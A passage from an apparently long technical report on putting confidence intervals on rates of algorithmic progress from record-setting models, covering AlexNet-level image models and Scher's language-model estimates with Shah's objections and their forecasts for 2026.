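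That would be a good result for six points if the errors were independent, but the record rule means they can't be. The fitted line falls by only 0.17 halvings in the 11 weeks between MobileNet v1 and ShuffleNet v1. If both models had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.34 halvings, ShuffleNet v1 would need more compute than MobileNet v1 37% of the time. In those cases it would not be a record, and the analyst would be fitting a different list of models.

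The rule also makes any list of records look like a trend. Six unrelated numbers have a 1 in 720 chance of being in descending order, but six records always are, even if nothing has improved. Testing them as ordinary observations therefore mistakes that order for evidence of progress.

Small scatter among records is also weak evidence that the compute estimates are good. The lowest of ten equally noisy estimates varies only about 60% as much as a single estimate, so records tend to scatter less than the estimates they come from. The scatter also does not reveal an error at one end of the series, such as one involving the last 28 epochs of AlexNet's training.

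Finally, the interval measures how well the six records determine the slope if compute fell at a constant rate. It doesn't allow for a break or a pause. Rebuilding the series without AlexNet gave 11.9 months, which is outside the interval.

### Compute as a random walk

Forecasters of technology costs have a different model for short, trending series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

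yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

A shock in a regression affects only one observation, while shocks in a random walk persist and add up. A compute series has both kinds. A wrong epoch count affects the compute estimate for one model, but a useful invention such as batch normalisation carries over into later models.

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk model by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer, from past dates using only the data available by then. For most of these tests they used only six data points per forecast, which they called "admittedly very small", because that let them make thousands of forecasts. The forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the model predicted. On average, the model also forecast better than a regression on time, especially over short horizons.

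The drift estimate is the average of the yearly changes. When these are added up, every intermediate value cancels, so

μ̂ = (y_last − y_first) / (t_last − t_first)

The endpoint method, applied to AlexNet and EfficientNet, gives 5.47 halvings in 6.66 years, or 0.82 per year. The four records in between affect only the uncertainty.

The AlexNet records are unevenly spaced, so the variance of each change has to grow with the length of the gap. If dᵢ is the fall in one gap, Δtᵢ its length and r the rate, the variance per year is

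σ² = (1/4) Σ (dᵢ − rΔtᵢ)² / Δtᵢ

The sum runs over the five gaps, and the divisor is 4 because the data also supply the rate.

| Step | Gap (years) | Fall (halvings) | Fall at constant rate | Share of estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → GoogLeNet | 1.96 | 2.12 | 1.61 | 4% |
| GoogLeNet → MobileNet v1 | 2.58 | 1.36 | 2.12 | 7% |
| MobileNet v1 → ShuffleNet v1 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 77% |
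| ShuffleNet v1 → ShuffleNet v2 | 1.07 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 11% |
| ShuffleNet v2 → EfficientNet-b0 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1% |

The result is σ = 0.90 halvings for a one-year gap. Dividing by the square root of 6.66 years gives a standard error of 0.35. The multiplier is again 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 1.79 halvings per year, nearly six times as wide as the textbook interval.

Most of that width comes from one 11-week gap. The model assumes that very little can change in 11 weeks, so a fall of 0.9 halvings implies that compute is extremely volatile. A more ordinary explanation could be that MobileNet v1's estimate is somewhat high and ShuffleNet v1's somewhat low, or that two teams working at the same time published in an order that is little evidence of progress.

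Dropping MobileNet v1 leaves the rate unchanged and narrows the interval to 0.30–1.34 halvings per year, or one halving every 9 to 39 months. Dropping ShuffleNet v1 instead gives 9 to 32 months.

Data on other technologies give a second estimate of the volatility. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster have larger yearly shocks. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation of the shocks was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. At AlexNet's rate this comes to 0.65 halvings, compared with the 0.90 estimated from the records. Taking 0.65 as known gives an interval of 0.33 to 1.32 halvings per year, or one halving every 9 to 37 months.

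This borrowed figure could be too low. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that had no statistically significant improvement, which excluded cases with large shocks and little drift. They also found that a shock in one year tended to continue into the next, and that a forecasting model without this effect predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Doubling the variance to correct for this would widen the interval to about 0.1 to 1.5 halvings per year. However, part of the persistence they found may come from averaging prices over each year, and a list of record-setting models involves no such averaging.

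#### Records cannot rise

The random walk has a basic flaw as a model of records because it allows the lowest known compute requirement to rise. After EfficientNet, it gives a 22% chance that the compute needed to match AlexNet will be higher a year later, even though somebody has already matched AlexNet with 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A record series therefore cannot have the negative rates in the interval, but their inclusion shows that shocks of this size could have produced the whole decline without any steady trend.

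Terpstra's *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* avoids this with a walk that moves in only one direction. Each period has some chance of a new record, and if one occurs, the model draws a positive amount for the improvement.

A simple estimate for AlexNet treats the five later records as random events and the size of each fall in compute as a random draw. The average rate is still 0.82 halvings per year. Dividing the square root of the sum of the squared falls by the elapsed time gives a standard error of 0.42. Calculating the interval on the logarithm of the rate keeps it above zero and gives about 0.3 to 2.3 halvings per year, or one halving every 5 to 40 months.

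This version overcorrects because it treats every gap between records as a real pause and every drop as real progress. A smooth decline can produce the same steps, as in the earlier example of steady progress with noisy estimates.

### Two models and an assumed noise factor

If a series has only two models, both formulas fail because two points leave no scatter for estimating the error. The analyst has to use a noise factor from outside the series.

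The published reduction in training compute between ResNet-50 and EfficientNet is tenfold over 3.5 years. If each compute value has a noise factor of 2, its logarithm has a standard deviation of one halving. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the logarithms has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 halvings. A 95% interval extends 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 halvings either way, a factor of 6.8, so it puts the true reduction between 1.5-fold and 68-fold.

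For any noise factor k, the analyst divides and multiplies the measured reduction by k^2.77:

| Noise factor of each estimate | Range for the true reduction | Range for the rate (halvings per year) | Range for the halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3× to 31× | 0.49 to 1.41 | 8.5 to 25 months |
| 2 | 1.5× to 68× | 0.16 to 1.74 | 6.9 to 76 months |
| 3 | 0.5× to 210× | −0.31 to 2.20 | 5.4 months or longer, no upper limit |

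Once the noise factor exceeds 2.3, a tenfold reduction between two models is statistically compatible with no reduction. The interval also depends on the estimated reduction. With the corrected estimate of about 7.7-fold and a noise factor of 2, halving times range from 7 months to 20 years.

A longer gap between the models makes the interval much narrower, because the error in the ratio stays the same while the number of halvings grows. At the same rate over ten years instead of 3.5, a noise factor of 2 would give a range of 10 to 18 months for the halving time.

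Errors that the two estimates share would cancel, and the interval would then be narrower.

### From rates to halving times

The rate's interval is roughly symmetric because the rate is a difference of logarithms divided by time, and the errors in compute are roughly symmetric on the logarithmic scale. The halving time is the reciprocal of the rate, which stretches the slow end of the interval and compresses the fast end. In the textbook interval for AlexNet, the limits are 2.7 months below the estimate and 4.2 months above it.

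So the analyst should calculate the limits for the rate and invert each one. A common shortcut converts the standard error to months, then adds and subtracts the same number of months from the estimated halving time. For the textbook fit, this gives 12.0 to 18.6 months instead of 12.5 to 19.5, which is a tolerable error. For the random walk, it gives 14.6 ± 17.2 months, so the lower limit is a negative halving time.

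That shortcut also caps the halving time at 32 months, even though the halving time grows without bound as the rate approaches zero. The random-walk interval runs from 1.79 halvings per year to −0.15. Its positive rates correspond to halving times of 6.7 months or longer, and its negative rates mean that the compute requirement doubles every seven years or more slowly. Under this model, compute halved no faster than about once every seven months, and there is no upper limit on the halving time.

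An analyst can safely invert the limits on the rate to get limits on the halving time, because this only reverses their order. But if the analyst simulates a thousand possible rates and a few are close to zero, those few can dominate the average halving time. The median halving time doesn't have this problem as long as the rates are positive.

### Why resampling six records misleads

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. The analyst draws new datasets at random from the observed one, with replacement, so some points appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the model to each new dataset and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

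When the six AlexNet records are resampled, about a third of the new datasets will not contain AlexNet, and fits to those datasets cover less than five years. The bigger problem is that the interval can never include zero, even if the whole decline came from noise. Each record lies below all earlier ones, so any line fitted to two or more different records slopes downward. The only other case is the rare sample that contains one model six times, which has no slope.

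The bootstrap also gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, says people have it backward when they use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones. Resampling the gaps between the points and a fitted line understates the standard error by a factor of √((n − p)/n), where n is the number of points and p the number of coefficients. With six points and two coefficients, that factor is 0.82. The usual bootstrap interval also omits the larger multiplier that classical formulas use for small samples. For AlexNet, the two effects together would narrow the interval from 12.5–19.5 months to roughly 13.6–17.4.

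A more careful analyst could resample all sixteen models and rebuild the record series each time. This lets the list of records change, but the bootstrap doesn't work for a minimum. The appendix of *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) has a short proof for the highest value in a sample, and the argument for the lowest is the same. The lowest value in the resample equals the lowest in the original data whenever the resample includes that observation, which happens with probability

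1 − ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ

The chance that a bootstrap resample includes the lowest observed value is 64% for sixteen models and approaches 63% as n grows, so more data does not fix the problem. For the AlexNet data, the resampled minimum is EfficientNet's 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in 64% of cases, ShuffleNet v2's 10.8 × 10¹⁵ in 24% and ShuffleNet v1's 12.9 × 10¹⁵ in 8%. It is never below 6.0 × 10¹⁵, although the true requirement could easily be lower.

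Drawing much smaller resamples makes the method work in theory, but each resample must contain many models and still be a tiny fraction of the dataset, and sixteen models are far too few for that.

The bootstrap also cannot correct the selection bias. Hesterberg explains that its results centre on the observed estimate instead of the true value. If the record rule has made the decline look too steep, the resampled declines will be too steep as well. For very small samples, he suggests making more assumptions about where the data come from, which here means simulating the process that produces the records.

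### Simulating the whole process

A simulation starts from an assumed true rate and generates the kind of data the analyst would have seen. Farmer and Lafond did this for their cost data, generating artificial technologies and then applying their full forecasting procedure to each one. For a record series the steps are:

1. Choose a true rate and a starting level for the least compute needed.
2. Set the release dates of the candidate models, either by using the real dates or by drawing them at random with the same growth in numbers.
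3. Give each model a true compute value at or above the least amount needed on its date.
4. Multiply each value by a random error with the chosen noise factor. Give related models, or models from the same reproduction, partly shared errors.
5. Apply the record rule to the noisy values.
6. Fit a line to the resulting records, exactly as for the real data, and save the rate.
7. Repeat from step 2 at least 10,000 times, then start again with another true rate.

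A true rate belongs in the 95% interval if the observed 0.79 halvings per year falls within the middle 95% of the fitted rates simulated from it. This interval automatically accounts for selection. If a true rate of 0.6 typically produces a fitted rate of 0.8, then 0.6 stays in the interval and the analyst can see the size of the bias.

Step 3 needs care because designers have many aims besides saving compute. The ten AlexNet-level models that set no record used about 1.6 to 10 times the compute that the fitted line gives for their dates. A simulation in which every designer tries to minimize compute would generate too many models close to the record and exaggerate the selection effect.

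The simplest model combines a steady trend with independent scatter. Franke and colleagues trace it to work on sports records in improving populations, and report that it also reproduces the statistics of record temperatures at European and American weather stations. That is some reason to start with it, but AI developers copy one another's improvements, so the scatter in their results may not be independent.

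The analyst should also run the simulation with no progress, to see how much decline the record rule creates by itself. *Statistics of records* gives formulas for the same question in athletics.

The number of runs controls only the precision of the calculation. Hesterberg finds that about 15,000 runs are needed to estimate a 2.5% tail probability to within a tenth of its value. However many runs are used, six records cannot determine the noise factor, the spread in step 3 and the arrival of models all at once, so the analyst has to repeat the exercise with several plausible settings. The analyst can discard settings that rarely produce about six records among sixteen models with about the observed scatter.

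### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the rate, called the prior, which can come from similar series, and updates it with the data. A full analysis also needs a formula for the probability of the observed records at each possible rate. *Forecasting Records by Maximum Likelihood* (Smith, 1988) builds one for mile and marathon records. It uses ideas from censored data, which are observations known only to lie beyond some limit. In a year without a record, we still know that the year's best performance did not beat the standing record. Smith found that the mile record improved steadily from 1931, while the marathon record improved steadily until 1965 and only slightly afterwards.

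A simpler calculation is enough to show what the prior does. Suppose that both the prior and the evidence from the records are normal distributions for the rate. The updated estimate is a weighted average of their centres, with the prior's weight equal to

w = (1/prior variance) / (1/prior variance + 1/data variance)

The random walk supplies the data, with a rate of 0.82 and a standard error of 0.35, here taken as exact. Without a prior, the interval is 0.14 to 1.50 halvings per year. (It was wider before because the multiplier of 2.78 allowed for the standard error's own uncertainty.)

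Hernandez and Brown discuss three comparisons that suggest different priors. Optimisation software doubled in speed every 13 months, or 0.92 doublings per year. The compute used by translation systems halved about every six months, or about 2 halvings per year. In the fields Katja Grace reviewed, algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much as hardware, or about 0.25 to 0.5 halvings per year if hardware performance doubles every two years.

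| Prior rate (mean ± standard deviation) | Basis | Weight of prior | 95% interval for the rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | records only | 0% | 0.14 to 1.50 | 8 to 86 months |
| 1.5 ± 0.75 | software and translation, with their spread | 18% | 0.32 to 1.56 | 8 to 37 months |
| 0.92 ± 0.25 | optimisation software | 66% | 0.49 to 1.28 | 9 to 25 months |
| 2.0 ± 0.25 | translation | 66% | 1.20 to 2.00 | 6 to 10 months |
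| 0.38 ± 0.25 | Grace's fields | 66% | 0.13 to 0.93 | 13 to 93 months |

The broad prior is useful because it cuts the slow end of the interval from 86 months to 37 and leaves the fast end almost unchanged, while four-fifths of the weight stays on the records. The three narrow priors take two-thirds of the weight. Combined with the same six records, the translation prior and the prior from Grace's fields produce intervals that do not overlap, so either interval mostly reflects the choice of comparison.

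The standard deviation of 0.25 is also arbitrary, and it is too small for translation. If the compute estimate for the older system were off by a factor of 2 to 3, that alone would shift the rate by 0.3 to 0.5 halvings per year.

Available series also tend to come from fields that improved quickly. Hernandez and Brown note that the head of a company selling optimisation software designed that benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains. They also repeat Grace's advice to treat her estimates as optimistic, since people notice fast-moving problems more. Some series are too closely related to count as outside evidence. For example, using the ResNet-50 comparison as a prior would partly count the EfficientNet evidence twice.

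The prior's influence depends on the error model. With the textbook standard error of 0.061, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.25 gets only 6% of the weight, and even the translation prior shortens the halving time only from 15.3 months to 14. A prior seems harmless in that case because the analysis rests on the assumption that the six records are very informative.

### What to report

An author should publish the date and compute value of each record, and say how many models were candidates. Readers can then refit the line and rebuild the series after removing a model. The author should calculate the interval for the rate, then invert its limits to get the interval for the halving time. If the rate's interval includes zero, the author should give only the shortest plausible halving time and say that there is no upper limit.

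The author should also state the noise factor and its source, because it determines most of the interval when there are only two or three records. If the estimate uses a prior, the author should report the prior's weight and the result without the prior. A forecast needs its own, wider range. One year beyond EfficientNet, the 95% range extends by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under the straight line and by a factor of 6.4 under the random walk.

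For AlexNet, six records among sixteen models from September 2012 to May 2019 support an estimate of about 0.8 halvings per year, or one every 15 months. A random walk with volatility borrowed from other technologies gives a range of 9 to 37 months. The straight-line range of 12.5 to 19.5 months applies only if the decline was steady and the errors were independent. Neither range corrects for the selection of low estimates, so the true decline was probably somewhat slower than the fitted one. The decimal in a halving time of "15.3 months" is useful only for checking arithmetic.

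## Language-model series with many targets and few records each

An analyst with a single capability scale for language models can use any point on it as a target score, and so get many record series from one dataset. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did this for thirteen target scores in *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (December 2025). The best-known earlier estimate for language models, based on data up to 2023, was that the compute needed fell threefold a year. Scher's two main estimates for 2023–2025 were that it fell 16-fold and 60-fold a year, halving about every three months and every two months respectively. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

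### Thirteen target scores

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. For every multiple of five from 5 to 65, he listed the models that scored at least that high, kept the record-setting ones and fitted a line to them. His main analysis uses only compute estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". Slopes are in orders of magnitude per year.

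| Target score | Models reaching it | Records | First record | Last record | Slope | Reduction per year | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 15 Mar 2023 | 14 Aug 2025 | 1.20 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 15 Mar 2023 | 23 Apr 2024 | 1.85 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 15 Mar 2023 | 15 Jul 2025 | 1.04 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 15 Mar 2023 | 15 Jul 2025 | 0.93 | 8.6× | 9 |
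| 25 | 39 | 7 | 23 Jul 2024 | 15 Jul 2025 | 2.32 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 24 Dec 2024 | 10 Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 20 Jan 2025 | 10 Sep 2025 | 1.41 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 20 Jan 2025 | 10 Sep 2025 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 17 Feb 2025 | 10 Sep 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 5 Aug 2025 | 10 Sep 2025 | 0.32 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 5 Aug 2025 | 22 Sep 2025 | 1.05 | 11× | 0 |
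| 60 | 3 | 2 | 5 Aug 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 0.75 | 5.7× | 0 |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | 29 Sep 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | none | none | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the first four series. Weaker models had almost certainly passed the lowest targets earlier, but they lack a compute estimate or an index score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 in November 2022 but has no compute estimate. The series for a target of 5 therefore begins with a model that scored four times the target and probably used far more compute than the target required. This makes the decline look too steep.

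Some of the older scores are also less reliable, because Artificial Analysis estimated them instead of running the tests. Scher repeated the analysis with models from July 2024 onwards, most of which the company had tested, and got similar results of 17-fold by the median and 71-fold by the weighted mean.

### From twelve slopes to one number

The 60-fold figure is a weighted mean. Scher chose the weights by judgement, favouring targets with many records. He gave less weight to 5 and 10, where early models are missing, and none to targets of 50 or more. The weighted mean of the slopes is

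(5 × 1.20 + 5 × 1.85 + 8 × 1.04 + … + 8 × 4.48) / 68 = 1.76

orders of magnitude per year. Raising 10 to that power gives 57, which he rounds to 60. The median of the twelve slopes is 1.21, or 16-fold.

Two lines account for nearly all of the difference between 57 and 16. The target of 45 has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the total. Removing it lowers the weighted mean to 25-fold, and also removing the target of 25 lowers it to 17-fold.

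The result also depends on which quantity the analyst averages. With the same nine lines and weights, averaging the halving times gives 2.6 months, or 25-fold a year. Averaging the yearly reduction factors gives about 3,600-fold, nearly all of it from the 30,000-fold estimate. Averaging the slopes, as Scher did, is the most sensible of the three, because each regression estimates a slope.

Later work has mostly used the higher figure. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year and cites Scher among its sources.

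### What a short window does to the slope

The six records for a target of 45 cover only 205 days. The fitted line falls about 330-fold over that period, which is equivalent to 30,000-fold a year. The first record is xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same target with a much lower compute estimate. Scher points out that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. But Grok 3 accounts for only part of the steep decline, since removing it still leaves a reduction of about 3,300-fold a year.

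Noise also inflates the annual rate more in a short series. Sixteen equally efficient models with "likely" compute estimates produce a spurious fall of about 12-fold on average. That would be 2.9-fold a year over the 28 months of the series for a target of 20, but more than 80-fold a year over 205 days. Even with "confident" estimates, the spurious fall over 205 days would be about 8-fold a year.

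When Scher included the less certain compute estimates, xAI's Grok 4 became the first model in the data to reach 50. The slope for that target rose from 0.32 to 16.4, which implies that the training compute needed falls more than 10¹⁶-fold a year, but it is based on only three records in 63 days. The slopes for 55, 60 and 65 were between 8 and 9.4.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed being the first model in that series by a tenth of a point on the index. Its raw score was 49.9, which Artificial Analysis displayed as 50, and Scher used the raw scores. With rounded scores, the series would have started with Claude in February 2025, and Grok 4 would almost certainly not have been a record.

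The less certain estimates barely changed the weighted mean, which went from 57-fold to 55-fold, because the four absurdly high slopes had zero weight. The median jumped from 16-fold to 70-fold because it counted those four equally with the other nine. The median over the nine targets with positive weight rose only from 16.6-fold to 17.5-fold. With only the "confident" estimates, Scher's weighted mean was 47-fold and his median 13-fold.

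He also compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with an estimated 11 times less compute (7.8 × 10²³ FLOP against 8.6 × 10²⁴). If compute falls 57-fold a year, an 11-fold reduction should take 7.1 months, so Scher considered the check passed. But the check is weak, because if each compute estimate has a noise factor of 1.5, the 95% interval for this pair runs from about 8-fold to 280-fold a year. Scher had also picked the two models partly because both were close to the lowest compute for their capability.

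### Removing one model at a time

Scher ran a leave-one-out analysis and rebuilt each record series after every removal. The table gives the lowest and highest slopes he obtained.

| Target score | Slope with all models | Lowest slope | Highest slope | Range as a yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 8× to 13× |
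| 20 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 3.98 | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 | 9× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 | 3,300× to 210,000× |

The target of 10 has only three records, and removing one of them can make the decline nearly vanish or become implausibly fast. The low slope of 0.06 probably comes from removing GPT-4, because using only the "confident" estimates gives the same slope, with a series that has two records and starts in July 2023 instead of March.

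At the targets of 35 and 40, removing one model can make the line about three times as steep. Both series start with a model from 20 January 2025. Without that model, Grok 3 could become the first record four weeks later and raise the start of the line, much as VGG-11 does when AlexNet is removed from the image-recognition series.

Scher concluded that outliers were not the main cause of the fast rates, because the lowest slopes were still high. That is fair for eight of the nine targets, where the reduction stays at about 8-fold a year or more whichever single model is removed. This rules out dependence on one model, but it is only weak evidence against errors that affect several models at once.

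An analyst can also use a percentile instead of the single lowest value. *Small models, big threats* (2026) tracks a percentile of the sizes of models that reach a given average score on six benchmarks. For a score of 0.35, that size fell about tenfold in a year. Size is only one factor in training compute, so this is not a tenfold fall in compute.

### Neighbouring targets share models

One model can set a record in several of the twelve series, because a model that reaches a target of 50 has also reached 45, 40 and every lower target. The fitted lines are therefore not independent measurements of the same rate. The first and last records in a series usually have the highest leverage, and the twelve lines have only six different start dates and six different end dates. Five lines end on 10 September 2025, almost certainly with the same model, three end on 15 July 2025, and four start with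 GPT-4.

An error in one compute estimate therefore biases the slopes of several lines in the same direction. If the estimate for the model of 10 September were a third of the true value, all five lines that end with that model would be too steep. At the target of 50, where the two records are 36 days apart, the slope would be too steep by 4.8 orders of magnitude per year.

If n slopes are equally variable and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

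n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent slopes. For the nine weighted targets and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. The true correlations are unknown, and they are surely higher between 35 and 40 than between 5 and 45. Still, adding more targets between the existing ones would mostly count the same models again.

### Narrow bands instead of minimum scores

Ho and colleagues had already tried almost the same method in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used their own capability scale, on which GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.55 units apart. The appendix compares only models within a band 0.3 units wide, so a model far above a band cannot set a record in it. The halving times in the table are calculated from the appendix's rounded yearly reductions.

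| Capability band | Models | Reduction per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 12 | 5× | 5.2 |
| 0.9–1.2 | 11 | 3× | 7.6 |
| 1.2–1.5 | 9 | 400× | 1.4 |
| 1.3–1.6 | 7 | 300× | 1.5 |
| 1.4–1.7 | 12 | 10× | 3.6 |
| 1.7–2.0 | 10 | 40× | 2.3 |
| 1.8–2.1 | 8 | 20× | 2.8 |
| 1.9–2.2 | 9 | 10× | 3.6 |
| 2.0–2.3 | 8 | 2× | 12 |
| 2.1–2.4 | 6 | 2× | 12 |

The median estimate is about 10-fold a year, reasonably close to Scher's 16-fold. But moving a band up by 0.1 units, from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7, changes the estimate from 300-fold to 10-fold. On this scale, 0.1 units is the difference between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which many users would have considered close rivals. The bands also overlap, so these ten estimates are no more independent than Scher's.

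Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast capability rose among models with roughly the same training compute. They grouped models within a factor of √2 of a reference level and fitted a line if at least three of them had set capability records. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, so the estimates agreed no better than when capability was fixed instead of compute.

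They called the direct method "quite unreliable" and used it only to check another estimate. They also warned about turning the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 into a yearly rate, and the problem they described later occurred in Scher's data when Grok 4 entered it.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, challenged the analysis in the comments under Scher's post. He thought Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results. Both had a reputation for using enormous compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, and he expected that excluding them would lower the rate to about the level of earlier estimates.

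Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. He also pointed to the targets of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model set a record and the reduction was still 17- to 26-fold a year. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he still considered the drop in the weighted mean large for two data points and suspected that Grok 3 alone had caused it. Replacing the slope for the target of 45 with its value without Grok 3 brings the weighted mean to 44-fold, which supports his suspicion.

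Shah's broader complaint was that a method whose results ranged from 1.2-fold to 10¹⁶-fold a year could not be trusted, because choices that shouldn't matter much changed the results enormously. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in the exact number, but argued that the evidence could still change his view, because even the low results were generally above the threefold rate he had previously believed. In his main analysis, only one of the twelve lines is below threefold. His argument has some force, but selecting low compute estimates pushes all the lines in the same direction, so their agreement on "more than threefold" is weaker evidence than it appears.

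Scher also objected to Ho and colleagues' reason for preferring their other estimate. That estimate relied on only twelve Llama models to establish how capability rises with compute, and he didn't see why that was better than a record series with more models. Shah replied that the spread of the results worried him more than the size of the dataset.

They disagreed about what the comparison should include. Shah listed three reasons why the record lines overstate catch-up progress:

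- developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks
- test questions leak into training data over time
- newer models are more likely to have reasoning training, which lets them use extra computation when they answer

Scher accepted the first two as important limitations. He asked about the third why reasoning should be different from the transformer, which everyone counts as algorithmic progress. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a result, but no longer is for reasoning models.

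In Scher's own Qwen comparison, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B needed 11 times less training compute than Qwen2.5-72B but produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, also a factor of 11. Prices vary widely between providers, so the match is a coincidence. Scher considers such costs too small to matter for catastrophic risk, because a capable attacker could easily afford them, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to use a model all day.

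Training compute also leaves out help from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's total excludes the compute used to train the larger one. Scher includes distilled models because anyone catching up can use existing models. That is reasonable for predicting how quickly a capability will spread, but a developer without access to a stronger model might not match the measured rate.

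By the end of the discussion, Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also points to a faster rate. It finds that the compute needed for modest capability levels fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it covers.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher combined his results with earlier research and settled on 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. He offered to bet on it, but Shah declined because only a very large stake would be worth the time needed to settle the bet. Shah gave his own forecast instead. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model listed at 65.9 on the index and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They predicted the least training compute of any model that would reach 65 by 29 September 2026.

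| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied reduction in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× (4× to 63×) |

The central forecasts differ by only a factor of 1.6, less than the error Epoch AI allows for a "confident" compute estimate, so no realistic outcome could have shown that one was right and the other wrong. At the old threefold rate, the requirement would have been 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inside Scher's interval and just outside Shah's.

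Neither forecast has a clear answer, because the index changed after they were made. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 4.0, which dropped three standard tests, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The Decoder (2026) reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several more tests with harder versions and changed the weights. On 6 August, it put the leading model, Claude Opus 5, at 63. So less than eight weeks before the deadline, no model, cheap or not, had reached 65 on the current version.

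Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that differences between scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. For this reason, his gallery of models, which had moved to version 5.0 by November 2026, keeps the older scores in separate fields.

A fairer target for the forecasts would be a model as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whatever its score is now. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* (2026), a third-party page that quotes Artificial Analysis, listed the model's score as 32.9 in April. That is half of 65.9, while the top score had fallen by only a third. The new tests may be harder for weaker models, or the two scores may belong to different variants of the model, in which case the forecasts' starting point was wrong.

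Small models had clearly passed that level by the deadline. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, but that doesn't settle the forecasts without a figure for the model's training compute. If all its 27 billion parameters are active for every token, 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train it on only 1.9 trillion tokens. Qwen2.5-72B was trained on 18 trillion. Training Qwen 3.8 27B on that many would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used and above both men's intervals. A model that confirmed either central forecast would probably have to be smaller, activate only some of its parameters at a time, or train on much less text.

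A scale that does not depend on a fixed list of tests would have made a better target. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies Ho and colleagues' method to a changing collection of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists the model's score on this index as 144 and ranks 99 other models higher. Somebody could still resolve the forecasts on that scale by finding the least compute used to train any model scoring 144 or above, if the efficient models have usable compute estimates.

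### The same method applied to prices

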